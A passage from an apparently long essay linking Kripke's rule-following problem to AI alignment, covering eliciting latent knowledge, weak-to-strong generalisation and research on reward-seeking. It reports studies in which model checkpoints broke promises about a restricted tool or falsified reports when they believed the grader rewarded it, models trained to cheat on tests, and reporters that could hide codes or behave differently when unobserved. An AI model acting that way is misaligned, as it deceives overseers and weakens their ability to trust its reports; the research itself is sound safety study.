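| Programs that work | Sensibly, but she overlooks leap years and distrusts code that baffles her |
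| Nothing | She gives these verdicts whatever she values |
| Giving exactly these verdicts | She always takes the best option |
| Not giving these verdicts | She always takes the worst option |
| Programs that don't work | As in the top row, but aiming at the opposite of what she values |

One might expect a simplicity prior to favour the sensible explanation in the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it need not:

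1. Any pair that fits will produce the policy if we apply the planner to the reward function. The shortest description of such a pair can therefore be little shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. Given the policy, a few more instructions are enough to build any of the three middle rows. To build the pair that values nothing, for example, we write "ignore the reward function and follow this policy".
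3. Those three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
4. The bottom row reverses both the values and the planner of the top row, which also takes only a few more instructions. The true values and their exact opposite thus have nearly the same complexity.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the middle three, because it has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of each such bias, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational. Measuring complexity by running time as well as length doesn't help, because following a policy directly takes no longer than reaching the same actions through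 values and biases.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Even if her values and biases are complicated, they may be the shortest explanation of her behaviour, since they may be what produces it. In that case the middle rows, which build on a description of her policy, would be slightly longer than the top row, and the prior would slightly favour the sensible pair. Critics add that the argument seems to prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law listing everything that happens, but few scientists think this shows that simplicity is useless in physics.

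The comparison with physics is less reassuring than it seems. A physicist who only wants to predict what happens doesn't need to care where a theory draws the line between laws and starting conditions. We could likewise predict the reviewer's verdicts without separating her values from her mistakes, but we have to separate them to know which verdicts to correct. The difference in probability between her values and their opposites is also small. If reversing the values and the planner takes ten bits, the prior makes the opposite values about a thousand times less likely, but changing the language used to measure simplicity can easily add or remove ten bits.

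Inspecting how a person reaches her verdicts might help identify the correct extension. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are strong. Or she may want to lose to her opponent, whom she hopes to seduce, and infer from his confidence that he will win. Seeing the procedure in her head would tell us which, but only if we knew that the part we labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning, which is again a question about meaning.

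People often agree about one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and do, and that we didn't get these assumptions from watching behaviour. They call them *normative assumptions*.

### Why the evaluation simulator may be simpler

Rule B has a counterpart in the example of the vault with the diamond. There, the evaluation simulator reports what a person would believe, and the direct translator reports what the predictor represents. Developers could try to choose between them with a *regulariser*, a penalty added to the training score for some feature of a model other than its answers.

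Penalising complexity seems promising when the predictor is small, because the simulator needs a whole model of how people think, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues point out that the human model has a fixed size, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, counting the people in it is fairly easy. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes the translation longer. For a large enough predictor, the simulator would be the simpler reporter, so the penalty would favour it.

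They examine several other penalties:

- *Computation time.* The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But with ten trillion variables to search, looking things up might take longer. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the more hopeful idea, because some human reasoning is too hard to simulate quickly, though training may not include questions that need it.
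- *Reliance on late results.* The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, and the simulator has to wait for the predicted footage. But if the robber first disables the camera, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out whether he steals anything.
- *Working with other predictors.* The simulator needs only footage, so it would work with many predictors, and developers could penalise that. But a simulator could check which predictor it was attached to and give nonsense answers with any other.
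- *Inconsistency.* People could compare answers about nearly identical events. But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers would look consistent to them.

### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. It grouped most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. The table shows the main groups.

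| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with events | A simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same | It uses the predictor's state to pick, at random, a story that fits the footage |
| Penalise reporters that help to predict people | A simulator contains a model of people | It scrambles its workings so that nobody can reuse them |
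| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers carry useful information | It hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise using many of the predictor's variables | A few variables may show where the diamond is | Even fewer may show what people will believe |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression may discard what a simulator needs | The best compression may keep only what people would believe |
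| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | Only true answers should fit together after the change | It treats the alteration as a signal and simulates what people would expect |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger predictors | Updating a translator may be easier than replacing it | A new way of predicting may make it easier to add a simulator |

Another group of proposals relied on continuity. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. Raising it takes him one second on the first attempt, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answer is always that the diamond is gone. The simulator gives the same answer for nine attempts, then switches to "safe" on the tenth, although hardly anything has changed. Developers could penalise such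 jumps. But if the predictor represents the world as sentences, the translator's answers would jump too, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses a sentence's meaning.

Some entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hoping that the model would continue the series to the truth. Like evaluation-conditioned training, this does not determine where the series ends. The Center pointed out that simulating an evaluator only somewhat better than the best one in training might be simpler than translating the truth.

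These counterexamples describe ways training could go wrong, and some depend on further pessimistic assumptions. The Center wasn't sure, for instance, that a reporter could compute the troublesome compression in practice. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was no longer clear whether the problem had any fundamental difficulty, and Christiano put the chance of solving it in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

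### Correct, or likely to be learned?

Lewis and Shaw claim that being natural or regular helps to make a rule correct. The prize entrants needed to claim only that a suitable penalty makes training more likely to produce the rule they wanted. They had already decided that the direct translator was the right reporter. When a penalty turned out to favour the simulator, the Center counted this against the penalty, and nobody concluded that the simulator was the right reporter.

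Conflating these claims has an odd result. The translator may be simpler than the simulator when the predictor is small and more complex when it is large. If simplicity for the model made a rule correct, the right answer about the diamond could change when the developers bought more computers and trained a larger predictor. Lewis avoids this because his measure starts from physics rather than from the inside of a model. For the same reason, developers can't rely on his measure for assurance that training will find the rule it selects.

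A rule's simplicity might also be evidence that the reviewer follows it. She too had to learn her standard with a finite brain and limited practice, so she is unlikely to have acquired Rule C's hidden cut-off at line 1,001. This argument is weaker against Rule B, because noticing whether a program satisfies her is probably easier than finding out whether it works.

Kripke thought that appeals to simplicity can't answer his sceptic. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses once we understand what each one means. But the sceptic denies that there is any fact for "she meant addition" or "she meant quus" to describe, and showing that one is simpler doesn't show that there is such a fact.

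## Which extension do trained models adopt?

Developers need to know which rule their training is likely to produce, whether or not simplicity makes a rule correct. Researchers study this using questions whose answers they know but hide during training, because if nobody could check the outputs, they would have nothing to compare the model's verdicts with.

### Hiding the answer key

Suppose a firm knows, from years of use and from formal proofs, which of its 10,000 programs do what the user asked. Researchers want to find out whether a model trained on the code reviewer's verdicts follows Rule A, which approves what works, or Rule B, which approves what would satisfy her on reading. They could proceed as follows:

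1. They set aside the labels for the long programs.
2. They train the model on short programs, which the reviewer judges correctly. In another version of the experiment, they train it on programs of every length, using labels from a reviewer who makes mistakes.
3. They ask the model to judge long programs that it has not seen.
4. They compare its verdicts with the hidden labels and with the verdicts the reviewer would give.

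Only programs on which the rules disagree give evidence about which one the model adopted. If the model rejects the tidy accounting software with the leap-year fault and approves the correct program that baffles the reviewer, its verdicts fit Rule A and count against Rule B.

The reviewer cannot check the long programs in this experiment, but somebody else has. Applying the result to programs that nobody has checked assumes that the model will treat them the same way. A model that followed Rule A wherever anyone might have an answer key, and Rule B everywhere else, would pass every experiment of this kind. Few people would expect training to produce exactly that rule, but a model that could estimate its chances of being caught might come close. This doubt is about what the model will do, so it resembles Hume's problem more than Kripke's, and experiments on harder and more realistic cases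 can reduce it.

### Weak supervisors and quirky models

Burns and colleagues used this design in 2023 to study what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered. For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and GPT-4 gets 90% right after training on the true labels. If GPT-4 gets 75% right after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

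On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with an added training term that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over its supervisor's. So it did not simply copy the weak model's mistakes. But on the task closest to predicting approval, which was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues warned that the design may make the method look better than it is. GPT-4's training data probably included many of the language tasks in human-written text, so the weak labels may only have drawn out abilities it already had. A stronger model might also imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because its training text is full of human thinking.

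In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and tested whether these could find the right answer while the model was giving Bob's wrong one. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

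A model can therefore output one rule's answer while its internal activity carries information about another's. This is encouraging for efforts to replace an evaluation simulator with a direct translator, but the researchers had built both sets of answers into these models and had true labels to train the probes.

### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

Later researchers tried to avoid using some or all of those labels. *Easy-to-hard* methods train a probe or a model on easy questions with known answers and apply it to harder ones. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no known answers. One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, makes two copies of a question, adds "Yes" to one and "No" to the other, and looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that takes confident and opposite values in the two cases. Truth should produce such a pattern, since a claim and its denial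 can't both be true. But any other yes-or-no property should too, such as whether a certain person believes the claim.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests made both kinds of method look too good. In the usual datasets, truth is the most prominent pattern, correct and incorrect examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets that lacked each of these features and tested the methods on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model.

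They began with school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. For each problem, they picked a solution at random and added a character to the prompt who agreed with it. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, accuracy stayed within 5 points of its original level when they instead added extra punctuation to the chosen solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. They suggest that the character's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model's representations. A method that marks a solution as correct because somebody in the prompt agrees with it is following a rule similar to Rule B.

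Asking plainly for the truth didn't solve the problem. Canavan and colleagues used public statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers fitted the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked about accuracy, this was still true of every method except ensembles of one type of probe.

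Unbalanced data caused different difficulties. Developers who want to detect harmful computer commands will mostly have harmless examples, just as a code reviewer may mostly see good programs. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a random harmless sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. When harmless sequences made up 99% or 100% of the training set, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. The researchers had trained it on simple statements comparing numbers, so the balance of the commands couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

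The effect of imbalance was hard to predict. On the mathematics problems, two unsupervised methods did worse after training only on correct solutions, as the researchers expected. After training only on incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions about what ought to be done. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions scores in between. Several methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but none spread their scores much further apart than those of the opinions. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60% on the researchers' measure of relative confidence, where 50% means that the two kinds of statement contribute equally to the spread of scores.

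This matters because of indeterminacy, the possibility that no fact makes any verdict the right one. If the reviewer's standard doesn't settle whether the baffling program deserves approval, developers would want their method to be less confident about it. A method that is equally confident on both kinds of question will produce a definite verdict anyway, and the developers may mistake that verdict for a discovery about her standard.

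Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and combining unsupervised with easy-to-hard training. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and they acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial. They could see all these failures because they had hidden labels. Their main worry, which applies to better methods too, is that a firm using the same methods on outputs no one can check might not notice such failures until it was too late.

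### Do models learn to please the grader?

In reinforcement learning, a model may also learn a rule about the process that scores it, which researchers call the *grader*. The grader may be a person, but it is often automatic, such as a set of tests a program must pass. A *reward-seeking* model produces whatever it believes the grader rewards. If the grader is the code reviewer, such a model will follow Rule B. But if it comes to believe that tests have replaced her, it will try to pass the tests and ignore what she would have thought.

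Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that cares about their intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing a model's beliefs about who wants what. They used a language model to generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world where the grader rewards one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the other authority.

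Telling the model about only one authority had not worked. In preliminary trials, the researchers gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which EU law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The revised method sets two authorities against each other, which makes this inference much harder. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority for all three.

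They then tested *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of training, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

The researchers found a similar change when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turns out to require it. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

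| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. So the documents made a model that usually broke its promise keep it, as long as it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Developers who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model had learned to keep promises, when much of its honesty depended on a belief about its grader.

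*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, adds that the effect also appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. With one of the coding styles, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It rose far less for the model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

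Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and safety training might have changed the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but doesn't have to.

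Reinforcement learning can also make behaviour that developers want generalise beyond the training. OpenAI reports that training on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. This counts against the idea that training teaches only narrow behaviours. It is weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model would also do well on a benchmark if it expected graders to reward good behaviour.

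Even a model that clearly follows its grader's preferences may do so for several reasons. It might value reward for its own sake, or want to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking make a variety of related motivations plausible too. Models with these motivations may behave alike while somebody is grading but differently when nobody is.

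Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval a reward-seeking model was tracking is undefined when no grader is present. "Do what the grader rewards" therefore doesn't determine whether an output nobody will grade is correct. Kripke's extensionality condition would rule it out as an account of correct approval, because the condition requires whatever fixes a rule to determine the correct answer in every case. "Do what a grader *would* reward" covers more cases, but someone has to specify which grader and how well informed that grader is.

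### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Several researchers have used an idea from population biology to explain why reward-seeking would become more common during training even though developers don't ask for it. In biology, a trait spreads if the organisms that have it leave more offspring.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with success. Suppose half of a model's programs are tidy, and the grader approves 80% of the tidy programs but only 40% of the untidy ones. Approved tidy programs make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total, and approved untidy ones 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If training reproduces each kind in proportion to its approvals, the share of tidy programs will rise from a half to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. This happens even if the grader never considers tidiness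 and approves more tidy programs only because they tend to work better.

The paper includes a toy simulation of this effect. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. But a trait can't spread if no action displays it at the start, however well it would do.

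A related equation predicts the results of real training runs fairly well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to forecast how behaviours change during reinforcement learning, based on how common each behaviour was beforehand and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same approach predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

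In an equation of this kind, two rules that always earn the same reward keep the same relative frequency. If Rule A and Rule B earn equal reward on short programs, further training on short programs won't change which is more common, and the outcome will depend on the model's starting point. If the grader sometimes approves polished programs with hidden faults, Rule B will earn more reward and become more common. This agrees with the impossibility theorems about feedback, but it also gives developers something to measure before training begins.

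In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present trait selection decomposition, a general framework for measuring these training pressures. They aim to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the causes. *Physics of RL* proposes one candidate, hypothesizing that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

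A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts for 1,000 batches, and each batch makes the strategies that succeed in it 1% more common relative to those that don't. If all the batches come from one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of seeking reward both grow in every batch, so the trick stays more common if it began that way. Now suppose the batches come equally from ten environments, each with its own trick. Each trick grows in only 100 batches, while reward-seeking grows in all 1,000, so reward-seeking gains on each trick by a factor of 1.01^900, or about 7,700. Even if it began a thousandth as common as a trick, it would end up nearly eight times as common.

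*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after training even if it starts out very unlikely, as long as the training is varied enough.

The argument supports general strategies over narrow ones, but not reward-seeking in particular. "Do what the user asked" may also work in every environment, so varied training would help it as well. In the calculation above, both strategies would gain equally over the narrow tricks. Which of the two came out ahead would depend on which was more common at first and how often graders reward something the user did not ask for. More varied training might therefore help eliminate rules like Rule C, with its arbitrary cut-off at 1,000 lines, without doing much to favour Rule A over Rule B.

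### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman and colleagues tested how far language models extend addition, Kripke's example. They fine-tuned small open models on sums with up to a certain number of digits, then tested them on slightly longer sums. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on text.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at those lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
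|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Occasional slips can't explain these collapses. Lucie-7B's accuracy fell from 98.6% for numbers of up to 30 digits to 13.6% for numbers of 31 and 32 digits. If it had added column by column with a constant error rate per column, its accuracy for 32-digit numbers would have been about 98%.

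Barman and colleagues then tried helping the models. Labelling each digit's column raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer than any in training. The labels help a model line up the digits but don't specify how to carry, so the researchers regard them as an assumption about how to continue the examples. A different kind of help made the last digit of the sum much clearer in Llama-3.2-1B's internal activity, where a probe could read it 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7% (guessing would give 10%). But the model still got only 0.1% of the sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than any in training.

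Larger models also had trouble when the researchers stated the rule in the prompt and asked them to apply it one column at a time. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to zero. Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but carried out every step correctly in only 24 of them. A developer who checked only the answers would have wrongly concluded that it usually followed the procedure.

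All these models worked without a calculator, and most are tiny by the standards of late 2026. The figures show how some kinds of training generalise, but they don't establish a limit on what AI systems can do.

They also leave open which rule the models learned. Nothing suggests that any of them computes a tidy alternative like quus. We could say that Lucie-7B learned addition but can't handle numbers of 31 digits, or that it learned some other function that matches addition up to 30 digits. Barman and colleagues accept that their tests don't fully distinguish a failure to represent longer numbers from a failure to apply the procedure to them. Stabler's wire, which stops transmitting pulses after the fifty-seventh, can be described in the same two ways. But with a model, unlike the wire in the story, researchers can look inside for a procedure that carries digits, or give the model a better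 way to represent long numbers and see whether the correct sums return. The column labels restored some correct sums, which suggests that part of the problem was lining up the digits.

### When the only answer key is expert opinion

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose a standard before they could call any result a failure. Barman and colleagues marked the long sums by ordinary addition, which nobody disputes. Canavan and colleagues counted answers about political leaning as errors when the prompt had asked about accuracy. Højmark and colleagues treated the grader's preferences as a distraction from what developers and users want. If they had taken the grader's preferences as the standard, the same broken promises by the late o3 checkpoint would have counted as successes.

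The choice is harder when experts have only their own judgement to go on. Suppose experts have judged which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and researchers ask a model to do the same. In this imaginary test, the model agrees with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and a second group of experts agrees with those labels 75% of the time.

Guessing on all 100 pairs would typically give a score between about 45% and 55%, so a score of 60% would be modest evidence that the model had learned something about the experts' standard.

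Even a much higher score would measure only how well the model predicts approval, not who is right when the model and the experts disagree. The model may be a poor judge of research, or it may have detected a flaw that the experts missed. It may also give more weight to a quality that reasonable experts value differently, such as a proposal's ambition or its chance of working. And if the second group of experts agrees with the first only three quarters of the time, some pairs may have no settled answer.

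Researchers could carry out both proposals in some of the pairs and see which led to more useful results. That would give them an answer key that doesn't depend on the experts' first impressions. But they would have to decide that a proposal deserves approval for its results rather than for how promising it reasonably looked beforehand, and they couldn't settle that by testing the models further.

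## Does what the evaluator ought to approve fix the extension?

Experiments can show which safety proposals experts will approve, but not which ones they ought to approve. The correct extension might therefore be the verdicts the evaluator *should* give, even if neither she nor an idealised version of her would give them.

### Kripke's "should"

Kripke used his normativity condition against dispositional theories of meaning, which describe what a person *will* answer but not what she *should*. He called the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive".

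The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) sets out a "simple argument" for his claim. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green. So anyone who means green by "green" ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

The conclusion is too demanding, because nobody could apply "green" to every green thing. Daniel Whiting, who defends Kripke's claim, first weakened it to say that a speaker ought to apply the word *only* to green things. He later proposed that she *may* apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green. He also treats these requirements as *prima facie*, meaning that other obligations, such as a duty to lie, can outweigh them.

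Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that words have conditions of correct use but deny that an "ought" follows. On their view, calling a use correct only classifies it, for instance as a true statement rather than a false one. Glüer and Wikforss compare this with sorting things into tables and non-tables, which has no bearing on what we ought to do without a further rule, such as that everyone ought to kick tables. Hattiangadi adds that a real prima facie obligation does not lapse merely because someone has no desire to meet it, yet a speaker who has no wish to tell the truth seems to have no semantic obligation to do so.

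Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, agrees that correctness does not imply an "ought". A woman who means addition but wants to mislead her audience ought to give them a wrong sum. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, imagines someone who cheats a trusting grandmother with false arithmetic, a trick that works only because the cheat means plus by "+".

Whiting replies that lying about a sum differs from ignoring the weather. If I stop caring about staying dry and go out in the rain, I do nothing incorrect, but if I call a poor person "rich" to deceive you, I do something incorrect. Verheggen answers that the deceiver has chosen the right word for the purpose and deserves moral criticism, not criticism of their English. She still thinks Kripke was partly right, because the weather stops mattering to people who don't mind getting wet, while liars and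 truth-tellers both have to consider what their words mean when they choose what to say.

The critics seem right that meaning alone doesn't oblige anyone to speak truly, but approval may bring its own obligations. Boghossian argues that the norms come from belief rather than from the content believed. A false belief is defective, but a hope with the same content need not be. Similarly, approving a program can be a mistake in a way that wondering about it can't. The code reviewer's firm relies on her approvals when it deploys software, so she lets the firm down if she approves a program that miscalculates interest, whatever we decide about the word "green".

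Boghossian's remarks on belief also expose an ambiguity in "ought to approve". Someone with misleading evidence may hold a false belief that she ought to hold given that evidence, but the belief is still incorrect. Suppose the reviewer studies the accounting software, runs every test she can think of, and finds nothing wrong. Given what she knows, she ought to approve it, but it still miscalculates interest in leap years. If the correct verdict were the one her evidence supports, all her blameless mistakes would be correct. A normative answer therefore has to let the correct verdict depend on facts she doesn't know.

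### Are outputs good because people approve them?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first. Socrates points out that the gods' love then can't be what makes something pious, since it must already be pious for them to love it for that reason.

If the evaluator's approval makes outputs good, she can't approve a bad one. If she instead approves outputs because they are good, their goodness doesn't depend on her approval. Goodness then defines what an aligned system should produce, and approval, even an ideal observer's, is only evidence that the system has produced it, though an ideal observer's would be better evidence than hers.

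Definitions of alignment can be unclear about this. Hubinger defines an impact-aligned agent as one that takes no actions we would judge to be bad. This could mean that the actions must not be bad, and that our judgement is how we tell. It could also mean that our judgement is what makes an action bad. The two readings differ only when we judge badly, as with a harmful action that would fool us.

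Treating approval as evidence explains how it can lose its value. Suppose that 90% of a model's long programs work, and that the reviewer approves 95% of the working ones and 40% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 programs, she approves 855 that work and 40 that don't, so an approved program has about a 96% chance of working. Now suppose further training teaches the model to hide the faults in its programs, and she approves 95% of the faulty ones too. Her approvals now include 95 faulty programs instead of 40, so an approved program has a 90% chance of working, the same as one she hasn't reviewed.

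Some standards depend on approval. Indenting code by four spaces is correct at a firm that has chosen that rule, because the firm chose it. Approval can also be a form of permission. A patient's consent matters to whether a surgeon may operate, and not just because it is evidence that the operation is a good idea. A hospital may likewise be entitled to refuse a program that would serve it well. So even if whether a program deserves approval depends only on how good it is, it doesn't follow that an AI system may install a good program against the hospital's wishes.

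An outside standard works best where we can state it, as with the bank's formula for interest. It is harder to apply to the correct program that baffles the reviewer. Good software works and is easy to maintain, but the word "good" doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Saying that she should approve the program if it is good therefore doesn't settle whether she should approve it.

Kripke's sceptic would ask the same about every standard, since "good", "true" and "ought" are words too. Verheggen generalizes this objection. A norm that is supposed to fix what a word means either needs interpreting, in which case people can interpret it in deviant ways, or already has a definite meaning, in which case we have to ask where that meaning came from.

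A thought experiment suggests that ordinary use is not all that fixes the extension of "good". In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" to guide their choices, as we do, but apply them according to a different moral theory. For example, our use might depend on the consequences of actions and theirs on certain duties. Horgan and Timmons expected readers to feel that the two peoples disagree about what is good. If use alone fixed the word's meaning, they would be talking about different things. The philosopher Derek Baker argues that similar stories about the word "meaning" do not produce this feeling, so such reactions give no evidence that meaning is a normative concept.

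Suppose one firm accepts any program that works, and another insists that its staff can also understand the code. Both can describe their own policies correctly, but if they disagree about which software deserves approval, one of them may be wrong, however consistently it has applied its policy. Our sense that people can disagree in this way makes an outside standard more plausible, but it doesn't establish what the standard is or that there is one.

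### Could the standard be a basic fact about her?

Some philosophers think that facts about meaning do not need explaining in other terms, a view called *non-reductionism*. On this view, 125 is the right answer because the woman means addition, and the leap-year program is a mistake because the reviewer means to approve programs that do what the user asked.

Kripke considered the view that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, and called it desperate. He thought it left that state "completely mysterious" because it did not explain how anyone could be confident of being in it. He also could not see how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many answers without being open to a quus-like reading.

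According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have found this reply too quick. Colin McGinn objected that Kripke had simply assumed that meaning must reduce to something else. Boghossian argued that Kripke needed to show that facts of this kind are inherently strange, and had not done so. He finds it implausible that the meanings of words are basic, but is sympathetic to the view that the contents of thoughts are.

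McDowell and Barry Stroud go further and reject the sceptic's question. McDowell thinks it rests on the mistaken idea that grasping a rule always requires interpreting it. Stroud thinks the sceptic is asking for facts that someone could recognise without understanding any language, together with rules for getting from those facts to correct speech. Nothing could meet this demand, because a person would have to understand the rules to use them.

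Their diagnosis may well explain where the sceptic goes wrong. But as the encyclopedia points out, we can still ask what enables a standard to settle new cases, without assuming that the answer must be an interpretation or an instruction.

The view also has trouble explaining how a rule guides anyone. A natural account is that the reviewer accepts the rule "approve programs that do what the user asked", sees that this program does, and infers that she should approve it. Boghossian objects that drawing an inference is itself following a rule, so she would need a further inference to apply that rule, and so on without end. Wright finds a problem in the middle step. To see that the rule applies, she must already have the concepts it uses, and in the most basic uses of language we have no earlier concepts to rely on. He concludes that in those cases nothing really guides us. Miller replies that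 applying a rule need not involve inference, because a trained person can go straight from accepting the rule to acting on it.

Non-reductionism lets us take ordinary evidence about the reviewer seriously. If she says she approves what does the job, and withdraws her approval when a colleague shows her the wrong interest payment, we can conclude that her standard was Rule A all along, without reducing that standard to her dispositions. But her evidence runs out with the baffling program. A basic fact might settle that case, but the theory gives us no reason to think that one does.

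One version of the view would make such a fact very hard to find. Boghossian argues that if meanings are determinate, facts that don't involve meaning can't fix them. If he is right, two reviewers could have identical brains, histories and dispositions and still have different standards for the baffling program. No experiment on either reviewer could show which standard she had. Other non-reductionists don't accept this and hold only that we can't explain meaning in more basic terms.

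### Wright's best judgement

In his non-reductionist account, Wright says more about how people can know what they mean without inferring it from their own behaviour. He proposes that a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. He thinks the account can help explain meaning too, since meaning resembles intention in the relevant ways.

On this view, the reviewer can still give wrong verdicts. Her best judgement determines which standard she intends to apply, but whether a program meets that standard depends on the program. If she judges that she means to approve only software that does what the user asked, and the accounting software doesn't, her approval of it is a mistake by her own standard.

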